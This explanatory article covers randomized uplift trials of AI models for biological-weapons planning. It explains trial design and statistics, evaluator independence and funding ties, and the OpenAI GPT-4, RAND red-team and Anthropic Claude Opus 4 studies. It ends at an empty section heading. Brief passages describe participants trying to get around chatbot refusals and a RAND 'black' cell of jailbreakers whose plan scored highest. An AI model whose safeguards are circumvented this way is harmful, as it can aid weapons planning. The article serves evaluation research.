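# Credibility of Independently Funded and Developer-Run AI Uplift Trials

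## What an uplift trial is, and what makes one independent

An uplift trial measures uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without access to the model, then compare the results. Some trials concern harmful work, such as the steps an untrained person would have to master to make a biological weapon. Others concern ordinary work, mainly programming, where uplift is a gain in productivity.

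AI developers run some uplift trials on their own models, while nonprofits, universities and government laboratories run others. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers have voluntarily tied their safety commitments to test thresholds, and that laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. When a company's trial informs a decision about its own product, readers have to consider the experimenters' stake in the result as well as the quality of the experiment.

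Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because the word suggests improvement, while access to a model may change nothing or make people worse at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 rules for such experiments, prefers the neutral "treatment effect". It also notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for the difference between one model version and the next, which is not a measure of human performance. An uplift trial also differs from a benchmark, which scores the model alone on a fixed set of questions. A model can score highly on a biology test while the people who use it still fail at laboratory work.

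### The steps of a trial

A team might want to know whether a chatbot helps untrained people with laboratory work. It could recruit 20 adults who have never worked in a laboratory and ask them to grow a harmless bacterium and identify it within a week. Since the volunteers handle real samples, this is a wet-lab trial. In a planning trial, they would only write out a method or answer questions. Planning trials are easier to organise, but many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), thought paper exercises were a highly dubious stand-in for a real threat.

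Uplift trials take a long time to prepare. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says researchers must design and pilot tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants. He reports that one large laboratory trial took four people over a year. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so a company that wants results before launch is under pressure to run a short trial.

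Uplift trials cannot enrol terrorists, so they use students or other volunteers. How well the results apply to real attackers depends on how closely the volunteers match them in skill and motivation. Some organisations use their own employees, who may know far more about technology than a typical attacker.

Next the team assigns the volunteers at random, ten to each group or "arm". People who choose to use AI tend to differ from people who don't. They may be keener or more skilled, and if the volunteers chose their own arm, the team could mistake those advantages for an effect of the chatbot. With only 20 people, random assignment can still put most of the skilled ones in one arm. A careful team therefore measures experience with AI and with the subject beforehand, then randomises separately within the experienced and inexperienced groups.

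The ten people without the chatbot form the control arm. Uplift is the gain over their results, so it depends on what resources they have. Almost any help will look more impressive against a control arm with very little than against one with a good textbook and a search engine. Search engines now mix AI answers into their results, so an "internet only" arm may receive some AI help unless the team blocks it.

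Experimenters need to specify the AI arm just as carefully. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so a trial of one measures the effect of its refusals as well as its knowledge. To find out the most a model can do, experimenters use a safeguards-off version, which has no refusals or blocking filters. They may also train participants to use it, since people who have never used a chatbot will get little out of one. If the provider updates the model during the trial, volunteers in the same arm may use different versions.

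During the trial, the team watches for contamination, which happens when control volunteers use AI. They can open a chatbot at home, whereas control patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug, and cash prizes for success make cheating more tempting. Paskov and colleagues collected countermeasures from 16 practitioners, including restricted laptops, monitoring, and a post-study amnesty for people who admit to cheating. The main analysis normally keeps everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they followed the rules, because dropping rule-breakers would undo the randomization.

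The outcome measure defines success, here a correctly identified culture by the end of the week, and the team should choose it before seeing any data. If the task is so easy that nine in ten people succeed without AI, there is almost no room for the chatbot to improve the result. A narrow task also limits what a negative result can prove, because a chatbot that doesn't help people grow bacteria might still help them order materials or plan the work.

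The volunteers know whether they have a chatbot, and their hopes for it may change how hard they try, but the people grading the results don't have to know. In a blinded assessment, the team removes anything that identifies which group produced the work, shuffles the samples or written answers, and gives them to graders who have no other part in the study. Two graders mark the same work so that the team can report how often they agree.

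In a preregistered trial, the team publicly files its hypotheses, main outcome and method of analysis before the results are known, and later reports any departure from them. Without that record, a team that measured eight outcomes could publish only the two that suited it. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state in advance which results would change their judgment of a model's risk, to guard against "goal-post shifting". Righetti recommends registering outside experts' predictions as well, because a finding is easier to interpret when compared with what informed people expected.

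### Chance and the size of a trial

Suppose six of the ten people with the chatbot succeed, and three of the ten without it. The success rates are 60% and 30%, so a headline could fairly report that the chatbot doubled success. But if one person in each arm had fared differently, the result might have been five successes with the chatbot and four without.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of effects compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. For a ratio, the standard calculation uses logarithms. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the team repeated the trial, is √(1/6 − 1/10 + 1/3 − 1/10) = √0.3, or about 0.55. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives −0.38 and 1.77. Converting these back from logarithms gives an interval of about 0.7 to 5.9. The data are therefore compatible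 with the chatbot cutting success by nearly a third, increasing it almost sixfold, or having no effect, which is a ratio of 1.

If each arm had 100 people and the success rates stayed the same, 60 would succeed with the chatbot and 30 without. The ratio would still be 2.0, but the standard error would fall to about 0.17 and the interval would shrink to about 1.4 to 2.8. A real benefit would then be hard to doubt, though its size would still be uncertain. The ratio also doesn't show the starting rate. Going from three successes in a thousand to six is also a doubling, but the gain is 0.3 percentage points instead of 30, so a reader needs both the ratio and the percentage-point gain.

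Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true rates in the two arms are 60% and 30%, a trial with ten people per arm has roughly one chance in four of finding a statistically significant difference, conventionally a gap so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Raising the power to 80% would take about 42 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would require about 72 people per arm for the same power. A reader can therefore learn little from a finding of "no significant uplift" without knowing how large an uplift the trial could have detected. The effects that do reach significance in small trials are, on average, exaggerated.

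Not everyone accepts this standard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that formal hypothesis tests and efforts to achieve statistical power do not make sense for uplift studies, and recommends describing in detail where and how AI helps people. It argues this partly on the premise that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That premise is weaker for a developer whose own policy requires stronger safeguards above a threshold. A description can explain why a chatbot helped, which a success rate cannot, but anyone deciding whether a threshold has been crossed still needs an estimate and its margin of error.

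### Four ties to a developer

Even a well-designed trial can leave doubts about the people behind it. An independent trial is run by a body other than the model's developer, but that body may still depend on the developer for money, access to the model, staff, or permission to publish. A trial can have one of these ties without the others. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which concerns outside bodies that would check AI companies, likewise treats payment separately from access and publication.

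A developer may support a trial by paying for all of it or by supplying free use of its model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks investigators to disclose both kinds of support, along with who had authority over the design, the analysis and the decision to publish. The paper covers subtle influence on the choice of tasks and measures as much as outright distortion. Funders can pay for a trial without controlling it. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defends fair pay for evaluators and describes an accompanying conflict-of-interest policy. Paskov and colleagues report that operating income and philanthropic gifts paid for their work at RAND, a research organisation, and state that donors have no influence over findings, though readers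 have to take part of that assurance on trust.

Access matters most when a model is not publicly available, because an unreleased model or a version without safeguards normally has to come from its developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator who hopes for early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company pays them nothing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, publishes principles meant to protect its independence as an evaluator.

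Staff ties can be less visible. A developer's employees may design the tasks or grade the answers, and people move between companies and the groups that evaluate them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field own shares in AI companies. It recommends public registers of interests and cooling-off periods for people who make such moves, as in financial auditing.

Biological trials can contain details that would help an attacker, so a right to remove specific passages is reasonable, but this does not justify a right to block unwelcome findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when outside evaluators work inside AI companies, the developer should have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether a redaction affects the conclusions.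 Contracts can secure such terms, although an evaluator with little bargaining power may not get them. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were not expected to be made public, for proprietary or security reasons.

The bacterium trial shows that a study can have some ties to a developer without having others. A university could run it with a charity's money and its own staff, yet test an unreleased model under a contract that lets the developer stop publication. The trial would then be independent in money and staff but depend on the developer for access and publication. If the developer instead paid the university to study a chatbot already on sale, under a contract that guaranteed publication whatever the outcome, money would be the only tie. Calling both studies "independent" would hide the fact that the developer could suppress an unwelcome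 result only in the first.

### Which result would a developer want?

A tie to an AI developer matters because the developer may have an interest in the result, whether that is low uplift or high. Low misuse uplift makes release easier, since a company can argue that its model gives an attacker little beyond what the internet already offers. A company can get a low figure by testing only the version with safeguards in place. As McCaslin and colleagues explain, this makes the model look less dangerous than it may prove once users find ways around the safeguards. They compare the field with older industries, citing tobacco companies' flawed research and the drug maker Merck's concealment of worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. In those cases, as in much of the medical research on industry sponsorship, the seller gained by making the product look safe.

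An AI developer can also gain from the opposite finding, that misuse uplift is high. This finding supports calls for regulation, whose costs a large company may bear more easily than a small rival. It can also advertise the model's capability, because customers may infer that a model able to guide a novice through difficult biology will be useful for many other tasks. In productivity trials the incentive is simpler, since a large gain helps sell the product. The stated purpose of a trial therefore matters. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators specify why they developed a test and which risks or opportunities it examines.

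A result against interest is a finding unwelcome to the body that paid for or ran the study. If a company's own trial found that its coding assistant slowed programmers down, few readers would suspect the company of arranging that outcome. The finding could still be wrong, but commercial bias would be an unlikely cause. Independent bodies can also report results against interest. For example, a charity founded to warn about dangerous AI may find alarming results useful for raising money, so a null result from its own trial goes against its interest.

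In misuse trials run by developers, it is harder to tell whether a result goes against the developer's interest, because the same high figure may delay a release and impress investors. Postponing a launch or adding costly safeguards offers some evidence that the result was unwelcome, because the company gives up revenue. A warning in a press release is weaker evidence because it costs almost nothing. Even a result that clearly goes against the developer's interest does not make up for a sample of only ten people per arm, and it shows only that one unwelcome finding became public. Preregistration helps reveal selective reporting, because outsiders can find trials that were registered but never reported.

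## Two early tests of bioweapons planning: OpenAI and RAND, 2024

In January 2024, the nonprofit RAND and the AI developer OpenAI published similar trials of whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack more than the internet already does. RAND announced its results on 25 January in the newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), and OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) on 31 January. Neither trial found a statistically significant uplift. Both tested models from 2023 that newer ones have long surpassed, so the trials are now mainly of historical interest.

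Governments had little other evidence at the time. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to test whether their most advanced models could help produce biological weapons and to report the findings to the federal government. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) observed in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* that the industry had no established method for assessing such risks and that much of the relevant expertise was inside the companies.

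### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4, its most powerful model at the time. OpenAI warned the internet-only participants that any use of generative AI, including the AI answers built into search engines, would disqualify them.

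The students used the ordinary version of GPT-4, while the experts used a version without safeguards that OpenAI kept for research. For security, OpenAI had the experts work at a guarded site, where staff watched their screens and took away their phones.

The study divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and Gryphon Scientific, a company with expertise in biosecurity, wrote one task for each. Each task involved a different agent and process, so that nobody who finished all five would have learned how to make any one weapon. The trial tested planning through written answers only. Participants had up to five hours and typically needed about three.

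A virologist from Gryphon scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which arm had produced them. The scores covered accuracy (whether an answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation (whether it contained new approaches). A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them with an automated grader. OpenAI also recorded how long each person took and how difficult they found the task.

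Anyone who missed an early step received no credit toward the accuracy score for the later steps in that part of the answer. This has some logic, since a failed first step would stop a real attempt, but Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a person who made one early mistake could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing.

Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty. On the magnification and formulation tasks, GPT-4 brought the students' accuracy up to the level of experts who had only the internet.

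OpenAI acknowledged that the completeness figures need some caution. Language models write long, detailed answers, whereas people searching the web often don't write down everything they find, so part of the gain may reflect how much people recorded instead of how much they knew. Long, model-like answers might also have given graders a hint about the arm, despite the blinding.

The measured gain in accuracy from GPT-4 was more than three times as large for experts as for students. But the experts also had the version without refusals, so their larger gain could reflect their training, the model version, or both. OpenAI counted refusals in roughly 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', including a few technical faults. It also noticed that students spent a good deal of time trying to get around the safeguards. It is unknown what the students could have done with the version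 without refusals.

OpenAI also counted the participants who scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, its threshold for concern, because an average gain does not show how many people reached a worrying level of competence. More people reached the threshold with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Results were similar with a threshold of 7. With a threshold of 9 or 10, too few people scored high enough on most tasks to allow a comparison. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know what level of uplift would be dangerous in practice.

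### The correction that decided the headline

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was not large enough to be conclusive. The judgment that it was not large enough depended on how OpenAI chose to count statistical tests.

If a chatbot has no effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% significance level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction guards against this by holding each test to a stricter threshold, 5% divided by the number of tests.

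OpenAI compared the arms separately on five metrics, for five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes 50 tests. The company's description of its method does not give the number by which it divided the significance level, but a correction for all 50 tests would lower the level from 5% to 0.1%. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and so make a gain somewhat easier to detect. Even so, with 25 people per arm, a gain would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) to pass at 0.1%, compared with about 0.5 at 5%, so a moderate benefit would usually miss the stricter threshold.

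OpenAI could instead have combined each person's accuracy scores on the five tasks and compared the arms once. A single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and a combined score is less sensitive to luck on any one task. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, argued soon afterwards that this should have been the main result. The Bonferroni correction, he wrote, is meant for fishing expeditions, in which a researcher without a clear hypothesis tries many unrelated comparisons and reports the one that looks significant. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that the model makes people more accurate. He thought the correction had hidden a real finding and so understated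 the risk, but guessed that this was a mistake and not a deliberate choice. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

Marcus has the stronger argument about the correction itself. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", an early warning that a model had become dangerous, and a warning system that requires overwhelming evidence from each of 50 small comparisons will miss most moderate dangers. OpenAI made a similar point in its own discussion, noting that common statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, while in this field a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. It nevertheless put the corrected result in its summary and the uncorrected one in a footnote.

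Some of Marcus's supporting evidence is weaker. He noted that on the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the 8-point threshold, against one of the 25 without it, and suggested that experts were four times as likely to succeed with the model. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. If GPT-4 had made no difference and five experts were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Formulation was also one of five tasks, and the correction is meant to discourage picking out a striking result after the fact.

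Marcus also observed that experts with GPT-4 did better than the controls at the 8-point threshold on all five tasks. If each task were an independent coin flip, that would happen one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. If chance had put slightly stronger biologists in the GPT-4 arm, they would probably have led on several tasks at once.

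The evidence for uplift therefore rests mainly on total accuracy. OpenAI gave no p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the model had no effect) for it in the footnote, so readers cannot tell whether the result barely passed the 5% level or would also have met a stricter one. OpenAI also did not report preregistering a main outcome. Marcus called for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test.

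Even without the correction, the average gain for experts would have been less than one point out of ten. The correction changed whether OpenAI could report a gain with confidence, and most readers saw only the reassuring version. Anders (2024) reported the result as good news, "sort of", in the Semafor article *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further than OpenAI by describing the added risk as negligible. OpenAI had written that GPT-4 without refusals may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats.

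### RAND's red-team study

In a red-team exercise, RAND asked three-person teams, called red cells, to play a non-state group and write a complete plan for a biological attack. RAND wrote four fictional scenarios that differed in the attackers' aims and resources, and assigned three cells to each, for a total of 12. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot called LLM A, and one had the internet and another chatbot called LLM B.

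Each red cell had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, far more than the five hours OpenAI allowed. RAND recommended that each cell include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models. It published the design in 2023, before the results, which gives the study some of the protection of preregistration.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, met for two days to explain their highest and lowest scores, and then scored the plans again. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into one viability score using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, so a plan that is weak in either area gets a low overall score. In the third scenario, the cell with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology. Its viability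 score was √(4.50 × 1.25), or 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

*Viability scores of the 12 red cells, from Mouton and colleagues.*

Cells with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower than cells without one, with a p-value of 0.64. LLM A was associated with a gain of 0.12 points and LLM B with a loss of 0.56, and neither difference was close to statistically significant. No plan reached a satisfactory score on RAND's scale.

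LLM A's logs contained many refusals, and most cells that used it told RAND they had gone back to ordinary searching. One said it "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B discussed the subject more readily, but its users had to check its answers and sometimes doubted that it saved them any time. In the first scenario, the LLM B cell was pleased with the model and said it had found the information it needed. Its plan received the lowest score of the 12, so participants' opinions of a chatbot were a poor guide to how much it had helped them.

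Once RAND saw how much trouble the teams were having with refusals, it added a "black" cell of people skilled at jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards. This cell used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of any cell. According to RAND, its members did well mainly because they read the academic literature carefully, and they did not depend on the model for the central parts of their plan. Their score is also harder to compare with the others because they started late and only four experts judged their work, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

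RAND also added two "crimson" cells, whose members had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Both had access to a model, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and the lowest of all 15 cells. Access to a model did not make up for their lack of knowledge, but RAND had no crimson cell without a model, so it could not tell whether access helped at all. RAND concluded that who was in a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

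With only four control cells, that variation between teams could easily hide an effect. The internet-only cell in the fourth scenario used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, and received the lowest score of the four controls. Without that scenario, the models' average disadvantage grows from 0.22 points to more than half a point. A single uncooperative team could therefore shift the result by more than the effect RAND was trying to estimate.

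Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small. They wrote that their study could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The cell scores give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, so a difference had to be at least about one point to be statistically significant. If the models had truly added one point, a trial of this size would have missed it about half the time. The results are also compatible with a gain of 0.8 points, nearly a quarter of the average score of the internet-only cells.

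RAND's main conclusion, that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the language models available in summer 2023, is therefore too strong. Walsh also objected to the accompanying press release, which concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by non-state groups, although the exercise had covered only planning. Mouton and colleagues themselves listed other reasons the exercise could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous, including limits in the design and participants who lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers.

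### Who paid for RAND's study

In its funding statement, RAND says the study was funded by "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations", but doesn't name the donors. In the acknowledgements, it thanks unnamed AI laboratories and industry partners for secure access to the models. The study therefore depended on access that AI companies provided, though nothing in the funding statement indicates that they paid for the study.

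Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), a grant notice, records a $5.5 million gift in April 2023 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had discretion over the money and assigned it to a training programme and a research fund on technology and security. In an undated notice, Open Philanthropy also described a $14 million gift that he assigned to biosecurity. RAND has not disclosed whether either gift helped pay for the red-team study. The ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee later criticised RAND in a letter (2024) over its Open Philanthropy money and Matheny's seat on a trust that oversees Anthropic, another AI developer.

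The two trials also shared a contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks, trained OpenAI's participants and handled the ethics review. It also helped design RAND's study and supplied 18 of its 45 red-teamers. Gryphon was a natural choice because few organisations had its expertise, but the two null results came partly from the same people, so they are less independent of each other than the OpenAI and RAND names suggest.

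### Two null results, different models

OpenAI and RAND drew different conclusions, though they are often cited together as if they had found the same thing. In the RAND study, Mouton and colleagues found no meaningful assistance from the models. OpenAI thought GPT-4 might help experts and suggested several reasons for the difference, including its larger sample, its shorter tasks for individuals and its use of a model without refusals.

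The last of these reasons matters most when comparing a developer's trial with an independent one. RAND acknowledged that it tested only models with their safeguards in place, so its teams had to contend with refusals, as OpenAI's students did. Only OpenAI's experts used a model that answered freely, and they showed the largest gain in either study. GPT-4 could probably have helped them more if OpenAI had not turned off web browsing and data analysis for security reasons. RAND's null result is therefore some evidence about chatbots as the public could use them in 2023, but weak evidence about what the same models could do without their safeguards.

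RAND also kept its models anonymous, so outsiders could not check the results on the same systems or know which company might benefit from them. Walsh argued that readers will suspect a conflict of interest when companies pay for their own studies, but that giving the money to nonprofits or universities does not give them access to unreleased or modified models.

OpenAI had the clearer commercial interest in a low result, yet it ran the more demanding test of its model and reported the larger uplift. That interest could have had more influence on the analysis, where the choice of statistical correction favoured the company, but OpenAI published enough for Marcus to challenge that choice. RAND had no chatbot to sell, yet it overstated a null result from 12 teams. Its study was more independent than OpenAI's but less sensitive, so independence alone would have been a poor basis for ranking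 the two.

Neither trial had enough participants to rule out a moderate effect. OpenAI wrote that its sample could detect only very large effects, and that it had limited the number of participants partly because each one learns something about making biological threats. The safest study to run may therefore be too small to detect a moderate effect.

OpenAI used the same five stages to test experts and novices with GPT-4o, a later model. It wrote the questions and scoring guides with Gryphon, and rated the model's biological risk as low. Planning trials of stronger models have since found clear gains, though laboratory trials with novices have been less conclusive. RAND published a different conclusion little more than a year after its red-team study, in Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025).

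## Anthropic's trials of its own models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has repeatedly tested their biological uplift on people since 2024, so its work shows how one developer's trials changed as its models improved. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, compared seven leading AI developers and found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was by then a year and a half old.

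### A laboratory pilot with eight people

In 2024 Anthropic ran a small wet-lab trial in which participants followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic's post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reports no evidence of uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well.

A trial with eight people could hardly have detected uplift. If four people had Claude, four did not, and each either passed or failed a task, the result would have been statistically significant only if everyone with Claude passed and everyone without it failed. The control arm did well, which ruled that out.

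Anthropic drew a different lesson from the pilot, in which participants managed well even without Claude. It suggested that tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to put into words, might be less of a barrier than people had thought. Many biologists argue that laboratory work depends on such knowledge and that a chatbot therefore cannot turn a novice into a threat. The pilot supports Anthropic's idea only weakly, because someone who can follow a simple protocol may still fail at the much harder work a weapon would require. Anthropic acknowledged that the experiment was very small and the protocols fairly basic, and said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up and fund.

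### The planning trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's planning trials produced much clearer differences. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, with its extended reasoning and research features. Anthropic hired the participants through Sepal AI and Mercor, which supply contractors to AI developers, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

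The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one, so 1.70 may be too low. When Deloitte applied its updated rubric to an earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, the uplift was 1.53 times. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one error that Anthropic calls a critical failure.

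Anthropic presented these results as an update on RAND's 2023 red-team study, which it described as having a similar design. The designs are only loosely similar, because RAND's teams had seven weeks and chatbots that often refused requests, while Anthropic's participants had two days and a model that did not. Claude's larger effect could come from two years of progress in AI, the missing safeguards, or both.

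Anthropic had also set thresholds for the trial. It judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, just under the lower threshold.

Opus 4's ratio was too close to the threshold of 2.8 for the trial to show which side the model was on. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have given a ratio of exactly 2.8, and chance could easily move the average of ten people by that much. Anthropic reported its averages with margins of 11 to 13 percentage points, but did not define them in its account of the trial. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere between about 1.4 and 4.4. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the range is about 1.8 to 3.6, which also includes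 2.8.

### The decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for releasing models, bases the required safeguards on a model's abilities. The third level, ASL-3, applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One internal team tests the model and writes a report, a second criticises it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

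The uplift trial was one of several pieces of evidence, and the results were mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 over three days and saw a substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. On an automated virology task, the model scored 0.83, just above the 0.80 Anthropic had set as evidence of ASL-3 capability. But it did better than human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 27.

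Anthropic released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard and Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2. It called the stronger safeguards precautionary and provisional, writing that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", but did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Its policy required evidence that a model was safe enough for the lower standard, so an uncertain result led to more protection. OpenAI, by contrast, had presented its own uncertain GPT-4 result as mostly reassuring.

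The decision also bears on whether commercial interest shaped the result. Anthropic could have avoided new safeguards by pointing out that 2.53 is less than 2.8, but it set the number aside because it was too close. A sceptic could answer that caution also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company has built much of its reputation on it. Still, Anthropic had to pay for the safeguards, which included tighter security and software filters that block dangerous biological content.

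Those filters had a large gap, which Anthropic itself disclosed in its risk report of August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the filters, until April 2026, they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The gap does not affect how well the uplift trial measured Opus 4, but the precaution was less complete than the announcement in May 2025 suggested.

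### What outsiders could check

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, published a month after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the biological tests of eight AI developers. They used the Opus 4 trial as their main example of how little readers can verify. Anthropic had published average scores, ratios and thresholds, but not the rubric or an explanation of where the thresholds came from.

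Ho and Berg also found the upper threshold odd. The control group scored 25%, so an uplift of 5 times would need a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4 times, and the trial could never have produced the result that Anthropic had defined as significant additional risk. Anthropic also stated the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without a formula. Ho and Berg guessed that this means the gain divided by the assisted group's score, which would make it equivalent to the fivefold ratio, since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

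The maximum score matters to anyone interpreting the trial, and revealing it would hardly help a terrorist. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy is reasonable, because a rubric listing the key steps toward a weapon is dangerous, but they doubted that safety explained every omission. Anthropic could fill other gaps in its account just as safely. It gave the size of each group only as a range and did not report whether it assigned people at random, whether the graders knew who had used Claude, or whether it had settled on its analysis in advance.

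Anthropic gives its complete assessment, including results it considers too sensitive to publish, to its outside red-teaming partners and to the evaluators who test its models before release. This is a real check, but the public cannot see what they found. One partner, Deloitte, graded the planning trial, carried out the expert questioning and wrote the 33 knowledge questions, so a mistaken assumption at Deloitte could have affected three of the tests behind the decision.

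Ho and Berg concluded that readers could do little more than trust the companies' results. They argued that developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities or to test for them too lightly. They suggested that readers might put more trust in tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, but noted that these bodies often lack access to new models before release.

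Anthropic faced this criticism despite disclosing more than its rivals, and readers could question its fivefold threshold only because it had published it. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found no clear thresholds for individual tests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three developers' reports against the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard, places the Claude 4 report among the most detailed of spring 2025.

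Despite these objections, Ho and Berg thought that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its ASL-3 safeguards. They argued that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, partly because none of the tests measured hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. But the tests made the danger plausible, and nobody had better evidence to dismiss it. Their argument supports the precaution but not the precise figure of 2.53. Someone who thinks a model should be restricted only after its danger has been demonstrated could draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

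### PhD biologists and a virus protocol

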